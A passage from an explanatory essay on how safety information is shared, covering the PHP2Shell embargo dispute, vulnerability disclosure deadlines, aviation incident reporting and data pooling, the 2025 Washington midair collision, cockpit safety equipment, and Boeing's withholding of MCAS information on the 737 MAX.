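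An outside audit in 2024 had pointed to one of the flaws. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could take over a server with the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of the code had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, until a review by AI companies raised the alarm in August 2026.

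The developers then prepared patches under an embargo, but it broke shortly before the planned release. A forum user who didn't know about the embargo revealed the news, Tom's Hardware reported in *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The flaws' identification numbers also leaked, and PHP brought the release forward, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

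Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software, had meanwhile shipped the fixes to its customers early. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up.

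The evidence on this point conflicts. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the official patch release. If attackers already knew about the flaws, Chainguard had a reasonable case for protecting its customers. But early patches also increased the risk to everyone still waiting. A company in that position should at least press the coordinator to release the fix to everyone.

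Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described a milder outcome than many had feared. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries, including one on a network linked to the US government. In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to tell, because the shutdowns and rapid patching may have kept the damage small.

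The case supports deadlines but also shows their limits. A firm 90-day limit after the 2024 audit might have forced a decision two years earlier. But the secrecy that began in August 2026 ended in a leak after between 51 and 81 days, before a 90-day deadline would have expired. Two days after the release, somebody published another serious PHP flaw. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported on 19 November that a fix for that flaw was still on the way.

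Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan drew on the PHP case and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This respects the people who have to write the fix, but it would not have helped in 2024, when the maintainers knew about the problem and could not agree on what to do.

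### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets a much shorter deadline, though for a different purpose. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but they don't have to tell competitors.

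While legislators were negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned that it would give many government agencies a list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal. The final version lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. This reduces the danger, but that team still has the information.

The law also would not have resolved the complaint that US senators made about Meltdown. Intel told no government because it knew of no attacks, and the EU reporting duty likewise begins only when a manufacturer knows of an attack. So a company can still keep a flaw secret from governments if a researcher has found it and no attacker seems to be using it.

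### Is 90 days still right?

At the rediscovery rate of 20% a year used in the previous section, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 5%. If AI raised the rate to 20% a month, an invented figure, the chance would be about 49% over 90 days and 20% over 30 days. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days would then mostly protect users from attackers who lack good AI tools.

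But a shorter deadline protects users only if the fix also comes sooner. Among the 57 reports from 2026 that Project Zero listed as resolved by early November, the median fix took 42 days. Only 19 were fixed within 30 days, and 36 within 60. If vendors had worked no faster under a 30-day deadline, Project Zero would have published two-thirds of these flaws before a fix existed. The 2019 argument that publishing unfixed flaws barely helps attackers is also weaker now, because it depended on turning a report into an attack being slow and expensive.

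Vendors made similar objections when Silvanovich's team consulted them. They warned that deadlines could push less serious flaws ahead of more serious ones, and that companies facing an impossible target might stop trying to meet it. So her team reduced the limit in steps, which seems sensible for companies such as Apple and Microsoft that can hire more engineers. For a volunteer project, a 30-day limit is reasonable mainly when the finder also supplies a working fix or pays someone to write one. Chips and industrial equipment will sometimes need longer whatever the limit, and both Google and Anthropic still allow exceptions.

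## How airlines pool incident reports and flight data

In aviation, getting a pilot to admit a mistake and finding out whether crews at other airlines are making it too is harder than deciding when to publish it. Nobody can exploit a pilot's misreading of a chart, whereas attackers can exploit a software flaw as soon as they learn of it, so the people who find software flaws and the vendors argue mostly about when to publish. The United States built its aviation reporting system after a 1974 crash that repeated another airline's narrow escape six weeks earlier.

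### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and strong winds. The controller cleared the crew for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The captain took this to mean they could descend straight to 1,800 feet, although that altitude was safe only nearer the airport. On the way down he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the area, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800. The plane hit a hill in Virginia at about 1,675 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

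A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in October, as NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out, landed safely, and only then realised how low they had been. They reported the incident through a programme their airline had started that January, which let pilots report incidents anonymously and without punishment. According to the 1975 crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, several other company pilots read the chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), make changes. It did send its own crews a notice that being cleared for an approach would "generally put the flightcrew on their own".

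United contacted the FAA's staff at the Dulles tower about this, although NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists it as a warning that United shared only within the company. Other airlines had no way of hearing about it. Linda Connell, who later directed the national reporting system, said the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information" (AOPA, *Secret is safe*).

The FAA had older warnings too. The US Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote that pilots and controllers disagreed about what such a clearance allowed, and that the result could be disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December but cancelled the notice six months later. The crash was only partly a failure to share, because none of these organisations had the job of collecting such warnings, seeing that they matched, and telling every airline.

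### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses told NTSB investigators that pilots and controllers didn't report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In spring 1975 the FAA invited them to report directly to the agency and promised to waive most penalties. According to AOPA, the FAA received no reports in six months. Few people wanted to confess to an agency that could suspend a pilot's licence, even with that promise.

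Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA had earlier run a supposedly cooperative study of near collisions, and that many participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. The FAA turned to NASA, which was already studying human error in flight and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA paid for it and NASA ran it.

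A pilot who files a report puts their name and contact details on a detachable strip. An analyst reads the report and may call the pilot with questions. The analyst then sends the strip back as a receipt, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify a person or company. Aviation organisations agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA made changes that kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The changes protected companies as well as pilots, but made it harder to see whether a problem was specific to one type of aircraft.

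The reporter gets two kinds of legal protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the same violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension under four conditions, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
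- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

Reynard argues in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a reporting system could perhaps succeed without the waiver but not without the bar on using reports. Reynard directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996 and had watched the FAA try to abolish the waiver. Under the original waiver, one person's report protected everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, complained that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots over two years, while 324 had gone ahead. He also said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

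Bond had a point, since the waiver was stopping about a quarter of the cases against airline pilots. But John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that 28% of the halted cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report. ASRS was also receiving over 5,000 reports a year, more than the 2,000 its designers had expected, and only about 3% concerned matters the FAA might punish. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to the person who filed the report and adding the condition about earlier violations. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have ended the whole programme.

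ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In one case, pilots reported blinding light from the mirrors of an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert, and the plant's operators repositioned the mirrors after ASRS issued an alert. Most reports don't lead to such a direct fix, but Reynard's staff found that they could not tell in advance which ones were trivial, because a dull report sometimes completed a pattern.

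### What airlines collect themselves

NASA learns only what people choose to write down, and it can't compare their accounts with what the aircraft did. Airlines can do both.

American Airlines began the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994, and most US airlines now have one. An employee reports a mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The three must agree on a response, which is normally training or a change of procedure instead of a penalty. The programme excludes deliberate violations, crimes and reports of flying drunk. Unlike NASA, the committee knows which airline, aircraft and crew were involved, so it can get the problem fixed directly.

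The other source is flight data monitoring, known in the US as Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). A recorder on the aircraft logs measurements such as speed, height and flap position throughout every flight. Software picks out the flights that crossed a limit, for instance by descending too fast close to the ground. This catches mistakes that the crew never noticed or would rather not mention. The recording shows that a plane came in too fast, but a pilot's report can add what the recording leaves out, such as a last-minute runway change by the controller.

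An airline can't tell from either source whether its rivals have the same problem. The industry first tried to work on this together after two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. A White House commission asked for a fivefold cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. In 1997 the FAA and the industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which studied past accidents in depth and agreed on voluntary measures to prevent similar ones.

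As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer to learn from. In October 2007 the FAA and the airlines therefore launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which pools data from ordinary flights. Four airlines agreed to contribute at first, according to McCollum in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, although ASIAS itself counts seven that signed up. By April 2011 its analysts could search data from 7.7 million flights and 83,000 employee reports. Fifteen years after the launch, the 46 contributing airlines operated over 99% of US airline flights.

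### From false alarms to an agreed fix

The pool's first study was about warnings that a plane is about to hit the ground. Airliners carry a device that compares the plane's position with a terrain map and warns the crew to pull up if it detects danger. Pilots were getting these warnings on flights they considered safe. ASRS had issued an alert about extraneous warnings near a California airport as early as 1996. False alarms matter because crews who hear them often may hesitate when a warning is real.

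A single airline could see from its own recorders that the warnings went off, but it might have blamed its pilots or equipment. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that analyses the pooled data, combined recordings from several airlines with other sources such as radar tracks and air traffic procedures. Its analysts could then look for what the warnings had in common and identify the conditions that set them off when the plane was in no danger.

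The results went to CAST, where the FAA, airlines and manufacturers decide together what to do. In 2009, a year after the study, CAST adopted three measures based on it. When CAST adopts a measure, each party commits to its share of the work. A manufacturer may have to redesign a device, an airline to install it and retrain its pilots, and the FAA to change a flight path. Analysts then watch flight data to see whether the fix is working.

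Some fixes take longer. At Denver, planes landing on two parallel runways kept setting off each other's collision alarms. In 2022, after a decade of work, the airport adopted a new approach that brings planes to one of the runways at a slight angle, which keeps the two streams of traffic further apart. Everyone could see the problem early on, and most of the time probably went on agreeing what to do and redesigning the airspace.

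### Why airlines trust the pool

An airline that contributes data hands over evidence of its own mistakes. The FAA could use it to impose fines, rivals could use it in advertising, and lawyers could use it after a crash. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) describes the rules meant to prevent this. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE, which neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Analysts see only de-identified data and may use it only to improve safety. Nobody may use it to punish people, and a board with members from the FAA and the industry must approve each analysis.

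For years, these limits kept analysts from linking all the pool's data on a single flight, because that might have revealed whose flight it was. In 2015, after eight years without a serious dispute, the members agreed to allow it. According to ASIAS, a 2021 study of irregularities in the radio beams that guide planes to the runway would have been impossible without these links. The airlines relaxed the rules only after they had seen them work, and they might never have joined if the FAA had asked for this at the start.

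Contracts can't stop a journalist or a court from asking for the data, so Congress and the FAA added legal protection. A 1996 law allows the FAA to withhold safety information that companies volunteer if releasing it would discourage them from volunteering more. Since 2001 an FAA regulation has barred the agency from using flight monitoring data to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A 2012 law exempted the main voluntary programmes from freedom of information requests.

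An airline still can't be sure that its employees' reports will stay confidential if it is sued after a crash. In 1997 a federal court in Florida let American Airlines withhold ASAP reports from the families of people who died in a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a court in Kentucky refused Comair the same protection after a crash at Lexington. Victims' families also have a strong claim to the reports, which may show that the airline knew about a danger and ignored it.

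Airlines that contribute nothing to the pool still receive most of the results, because CAST circulates its safety measures to the whole industry and non-members can attend the twice-yearly meetings where airlines describe their problems to one another. This could encourage free-riding, but members see findings earlier and, since 2010, have been able to compare their own record with an anonymous industry average. For example, a rate of 12 unstable landings per 1,000 flights is much more informative to an airline that knows the average is five.

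Airlines also have reason to contribute because analysts can find only the hazards that appear in their data. In 2011 analysts had plenty of recordings from some aircraft types and too few from others. An airline that flies an unusual plane into unusual airports gets little from a pool that lacks its own flights. A cipher or a seat belt, by contrast, works just as well for a firm that contributed nothing to its development.

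### How much the pool has saved

People in the industry often credit cooperation with an 83% fall in the risk of dying on a US airline flight. McCollum quotes the manager of ASIAS at MITRE as saying that CAST achieved this in its first ten years. ASIAS instead describes the figure as a fall in the rate of fatal accidents. The two measures differ slightly because the risk to passengers also depends on how many passengers die in each crash.

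Whichever it was, pooled flight data did not cause the fall, since CAST reported it in the autumn of 2007, just as ASIAS was starting. CAST's own work may well have contributed, but CAST mostly spread safety methods it had drawn from accident investigations. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft and better warning equipment, some of which the FAA required. Nobody seems to have separated these effects. The starting point also exaggerates the fall. CAST measured from the mid-1990s, and 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely even if nobody had done anything.

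The record since 2007 is better evidence for the pool, though it is still weak. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. If such crashes had still been happening once every four years on average, the chance of a gap that long would have been about 2%. So flying almost certainly became safer. But every large airline joined the pool, so there is no comparable group outside it.

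The best argument for the pool therefore comes from examples such as the terrain warnings, where analysts found a cause that no single airline was likely to find and the industry acted on it. In 2014, CAST adopted its first measures that were based entirely on pooled data and not prompted by an earlier accident or incident.

### Do airlines gain from a rival's crash?

Airline executives often say that they do not compete on safety. The usual explanation is that one airline's crash damages the reputation of all airlines. If that were the full explanation, an airline would lose more from a rival's crash (L in the first section's inequality) than it gained from customers switching to it (G), and would want its rivals to be safe.

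*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that a serious accident cost the airline responsible about 1% of its stock market value, far less than the accident cost society. Accidents had little effect on demand for that airline before the US government stopped regulating fares and routes in 1978, and there was only weak evidence of an effect afterwards. The study found no clear effect on demand for other airlines.

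An average close to zero can hide two effects that cancel out. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, William Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal (1998) grouped rivals by how many routes they shared with the airline that crashed. Shares in rivals with a lot of overlap rose, presumably because investors expected frightened passengers to switch to them. Shares fell in rivals with little overlap, which could expect few of those passengers but would still lose business if people flew less.

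Airlines that compete most directly can profit from each other's crashes, but they still share safety information. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates why this may be in their interest. Suppose an airline would gain $50 million from a close rival's crash and lose $500 million from its own, and that joining the pool lowers each airline's chance of a crash by one in 100,000 a year. Helping the rival costs the airline an average of $500 a year, while the help it receives is worth $5,000. Joining is worthwhile as long as an airline would lose more from its own crash than it would gain from a rival's, provided it can't get the benefit without contributing.

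Airlines probably share incident records more because doing so gives up little competitive advantage (A in the inequality) than because they fear a common loss of reputation. Regulators and employees also push airlines to share, since pilots from every airline fly through the same airspace and many belong to the same union.

### When pilots' reports became a bargaining chip

Airlines own their flight data, but the reports come from employees, who can stop writing them. In 2008 American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots, the oldest in the United States, lapsed because the airline and the union could not agree on when it could discipline a pilot who had filed a report. Programmes at Delta and its subsidiary Comair had also lapsed. American and its pilots later revived theirs.

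The FAA's promises could not prevent this, because the pilots were worried about their employer. Each side also had a reason to hold out. Participation is one of the few things a union in a bitter contract dispute can withhold without hurting its members, and managers dislike a programme that seems to put some employees beyond discipline. Pilots could still report to NASA, which is independent of both sides, but NASA removes the details that an airline needs to fix its own problems. Passengers on those airlines therefore lost some protection because of a dispute that had little to do with safety.

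### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the Potomac River that crossed under the approach to runway 33. They collided at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit for helicopters. Even a helicopter that kept to that limit and stayed along the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

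Several databases contained evidence of the danger before the midair collision at DCA. Homendy (2026) presented the NTSB's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, and Price (2026) summarised the numbers in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source | Evidence near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
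| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in under five years | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |
| Automatic collision-avoidance commands to pilots | About 15 a month | ASIAS had data from ground receivers but did not actively monitor it |
| The FAA's risk-detection system | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA staff reviewed selected cases, mainly for broken rules |
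| The FAA's radar archive | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA did not use it to count such encounters |

The encounters in the third row add up to 15,214, the total that FlightGlobal reported. Most were probably harmless, and because nobody had defined how close was too close, an analyst could not easily have judged whether 390 a month was alarming. Ignoring the encounters within 500 feet, which happened more than once a week, is harder to excuse.

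The organisations that could have acted each saw only part of this. PSA belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the FAA's records of how close aircraft came to each other. The Army was not a member, did not collect flight data from its helicopters, and had no reports of near misses around the airport in its reporting system. Helicopter crews often did not know they had triggered an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, because their aircraft lacked the equipment. When one helicopter operator learned of its part in such events, it changed its procedures, which suggests that simply passing on the information could have reduced the risk.

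But poor sharing doesn't explain why the FAA missed the danger. FAA officials admitted at a hearing that its air traffic division had missed it despite having access to almost all of the data. The division's risk-detection system produced 874 preliminary reports for the area in about three years, and reviewers classed none as a near collision. They were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and an encounter could be very close and still comply with the rules because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airliners.

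A group of controllers in the airport's tower had also warned the FAA. After a near collision at almost the same spot in 2013, they proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the advice in later years but got no explanation of why it wasn't adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous areas on helicopter charts as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for places where aircraft might collide on the ground.

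NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* names the position of the route, and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations, among the causes of the accident. It rightly lists the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. As with TWA 514, the FAA had been warned and had not acted, even though by 2025 it had decades of experience with systems built to prevent such failures.

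The board recommended that the FAA define a close encounter and publish a database of where they happen. Publishing the locations should not discourage anyone from reporting, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not its crew reports anything. An airline or an outside researcher could then spot a dangerous route that the FAA had overlooked.

It also calls on the FAA to tell both operators promptly when their aircraft come too close. That conflicts to some extent with de-identification, since someone has to know which operators were involved. NASA's analysts keep the reporter's name on a pilot's report until they have asked their questions, then remove it. The FAA could likewise notify the operators first, then remove identifying details from the record before adding it to the pool.

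## How aircraft safety equipment spread, and what Boeing withheld on the 737 MAX

Airlines can share incident records with little commercial risk, partly because they don't design the aircraft they fly. Companies that design aircraft have different information, such as how a warning device works or what went wrong in a simulator test, and they can lose sales by sharing it.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) argues that some safety advances benefit everyone and give a company little competitive edge, and that Boeing and Airbus already collaborate on safety information and standards. It suggests that AI developers could cooperate similarly on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed this statement of research priorities, and contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google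 DeepMind.

According to the statement, no organisation benefits from AI incidents either. This may be too optimistic, since shares in an airline's closest rivals rose after its crashes. A better test of the comparison is how safety methods have passed between competing manufacturers.

### Ground-proximity warning

In the 1960s, about 1.5 of every million airline departures ended with the crew flying a working aircraft into a hill they could not see, according to the Flight Safety Australia article *Don Bateman*. Bateman, an engineer at the aircraft electronics company Sundstrand, developed a device to warn crews. It used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below, and sounded an alarm if that distance was shrinking dangerously fast.

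The FAA required ground proximity warning systems in 1974, the year TWA Flight 514 hit a hill in Virginia. It was the first of many regulators to do so, according to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*.

The device could warn too late of a steep mountain ahead, because an aircraft flying level towards one gets a steady reading until it is almost over the slope. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* dates the improved version to 1996. This version finds the aircraft's position by GPS and checks a map for high ground ahead. Airlines later used pooled data to study its false alarms.

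By 2015 the crash rate had fallen by 90%, to 0.15 per million departures, and many of the remaining crashes happened in regions where the equipment was not required. This is good evidence that the equipment works, but those regions may also have had worse radar coverage and airports, and navigation improved almost everywhere over those fifty years.

Airlines paid for this safety equipment, and Bateman held 40 US patents and 80 in other countries, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Sundstrand, and later its successor Honeywell, did not build airliners, so they could profit by selling the device to the owners of any manufacturer's aircraft. In terms of the first section's inequality, they gave up almost no advantage (A) with each sale and earned a cash reward (R). A manufacturer that had invented the device might have kept it as a selling point for its own planes.

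Buyers got the protection without learning how to build the device, so the protection spread much further than the technical knowledge. The mandate then extended the protection to airlines that might have preferred to save the money.

### TCAS

A device that prevents collisions is harder to sell if it works only when the other aircraft has one too. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and governments began looking for a system that would warn pilots when air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart.

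John Morrell, of the electronics company Bendix, contributed the important idea of basing warnings on time instead of distance. The system divides the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which they approach each other. If they are five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, they have 30 seconds. At 100 knots they have three minutes, and an alarm would probably be a nuisance.

Several manufacturers built competing collision-avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s. These worked in staged tests, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would produce too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports. Each system also protected an aircraft only from others that carried the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained very little protection.

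Researchers solved this in the mid-1970s by using transponders, the radio units that most aircraft already used to answer air traffic control radar. In 1981 the FAA chose a design based on this approach, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and took charge of developing it. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how soon each could reach its own aircraft, and if necessary signals the pilot to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio to avoid sending both pilots the same way.

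That coordination works only if competing manufacturers' units follow the same rules. A joint government-industry committee therefore published a performance specification, and manufacturers built and sold their own units to meet it. The FAA supported the research, while airlines and manufacturers contributed money and staff to the trials. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with its display hidden from the pilots. Piedmont, United and Northwest later flew versions that pilots could use.

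In 1986 an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, and Congress responded by making TCAS compulsory on airliners with more than 30 seats. The original deadline was the end of 1991, but Congress extended it by two years. According to *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), the requirement applied from 30 December 1993. That was 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision and 12 years after the FAA chose the design. About 25,000 units were in service worldwide by 2011 (Rosenkrans, *Appreciating Value*, 2011).

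The FAA cites safety studies in which TCAS cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. This estimate depends on pilots following the system's instructions, and it accounts for the few near collisions that TCAS itself causes.

A common specification can spread a weakness to every manufacturer's units, but it also gives regulators one place to correct it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew manoeuvred against its TCAS instruction. TCAS could have reversed its instructions to match the aircraft's actual movements, but its rules did not allow this in every situation. The revised specification came out in June 2008, nearly six years later.

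### The Windshear Training Aid

Windshear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its most dangerous form near the ground is the microburst, a column of sinking air that spreads out when it hits the surface. An aircraft flying into one meets a headwind, which lifts it, and then a downdraught and a tailwind, which can make it lose height and speed within seconds.

A microburst brought down Delta 191 as it was landing at Dallas-Fort Worth on 2 August 1985, killing 137 people. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) counted about 650 passenger deaths in 35 windshear accidents since 1964.

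United Airlines had already spent three years developing its own windshear course, which Simmon (1985) described in *United Airlines Windshear Training Update* two months after the crash. The FAA then hired a team to write a course for everyone. FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (1988) lists the team's members as Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, which had built competing airliners, along with United and two smaller firms. According to *Aerospace Technology-Windshear FAA-Boeing Windshear Training Aid Program* (1987), meteorologists and pilots' groups also took part, and the team had a formal structure for reaching agreement.

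The resulting Windshear Training Aid taught crews to recognise and avoid windshear, and to escape it by applying full power and raising the nose to about 15 degrees. Pilots practised in a simulator with windshear at four points during take-off and landing. The FAA sent the material to all major US airlines and scheduled commuter operators in July 1987.

In September 1988, the FAA made the training compulsory from January 1991. About 80% of the affected airlines already provided it, but not all of them had voluntarily adopted the shared course. Some, like United, had started earlier, and the others could expect a mandate because the FAA had proposed the requirement a month before it sent out the material.

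The same rule required airlines to install windshear warning and guidance equipment. The FAA expected the equipment to cost $372 million over 16 years, compared with about $53 million for training and simulator changes. Airlines accepted shared knowledge more readily when it cost them little to use. Almost everyone who commented supported the training, but most objected to the guidance equipment or had reservations about it.

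The training seems to have worked. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, four United crews in a row met microbursts while approaching Denver on 11 July 1988, and each abandoned its landing. But United had its own course before the joint one, so the crews' response may not have been due to the shared material.

By July 1990, the US had also had no windshear crash since Delta 191. The FAA had counted 17 windshear accidents in 15 years, and at that rate the chance of none in the three years after it distributed the course would be about 3%. But the lull began two years before the course appeared, and the FAA had also installed ground-based windshear detectors at 90 major airports. Windshear remained a danger, and in 1994 USAir 1016 crashed in a microburst at Charlotte, killing 37 people.

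### Sharing, purchase and mandate

| | Ground-proximity warning | TCAS | Windshear Training Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | Don Bateman at Sundstrand | Bendix and others, then the FAA and its contractors | Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed, United and two smaller firms |
| Owner | Sundstrand, later Honeywell | Nobody owned the specification, and manufacturers sold their own units | The FAA published it |
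| Who paid | Airlines | The FAA for much of the research, airlines for the units | The FAA for the writing, airlines for the training |
| Time to general use | Under ten years for the original device | 37 years from the first efforts, 12 from the choice of design | About five years from the contract to the compulsory date |
| Effect on accidents | 90% fewer crashes into terrain by 2015, partly for other reasons | Over 90% fewer near mid-air collisions, by estimate | Three years without a US windshear crash, partly for other reasons |
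| How it spread | Purchase, then mandate | Mandate | Sharing, then mandate |

Only the Training Aid involved competing manufacturers pooling their knowledge, and the FAA paid them to do it. Knowing how to fly out of a microburst also doesn't make one company's aircraft easier to sell than another's. Airbus was not among the firms the FAA named.

The comparison in *The Singapore Consensus* is therefore fair for standards and operating procedures. Song and colleagues claim little more than that, since they limit the comparison to advances that give a minimal competitive edge. It gives no reason to expect a developer to share a method that wins customers. Boeing behaved much worse with the 737 MAX than the comparison suggests, because it withheld safety knowledge from its own customers.

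### MCAS and the two crashes

Airbus's A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, put Boeing under heavy pressure to offer something similar. Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the consequences through internal emails, test records and interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but the documents it quotes are hard to dismiss.

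The larger engines and their position on the wing made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose seemed too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilot.

MCAS determined this from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each sensor had a one in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high on a given flight, software that relied on one sensor would go wrong once in 100,000 flights. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce that to about once in ten billion flights, provided they failed independently.

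On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a faulty sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cut-off switches.

The next day's crew therefore didn't know what had saved the previous flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

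### What Boeing left out

| When | What Boeing knew | What it told others |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots |
| March 2016 | Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | The FAA officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash |
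| August 2017 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on over 80% of the fleet | Boeing told the FAA and airlines after the Lion Air crash |

Federal guidance assumes that a pilot responds to such a failure within four seconds. The test pilot's much slower time appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about it, but no rule required Boeing to pass it on.

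Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual hours after its managers had approved the more powerful version. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two decisions. But Boeing employees had agreed as early as 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

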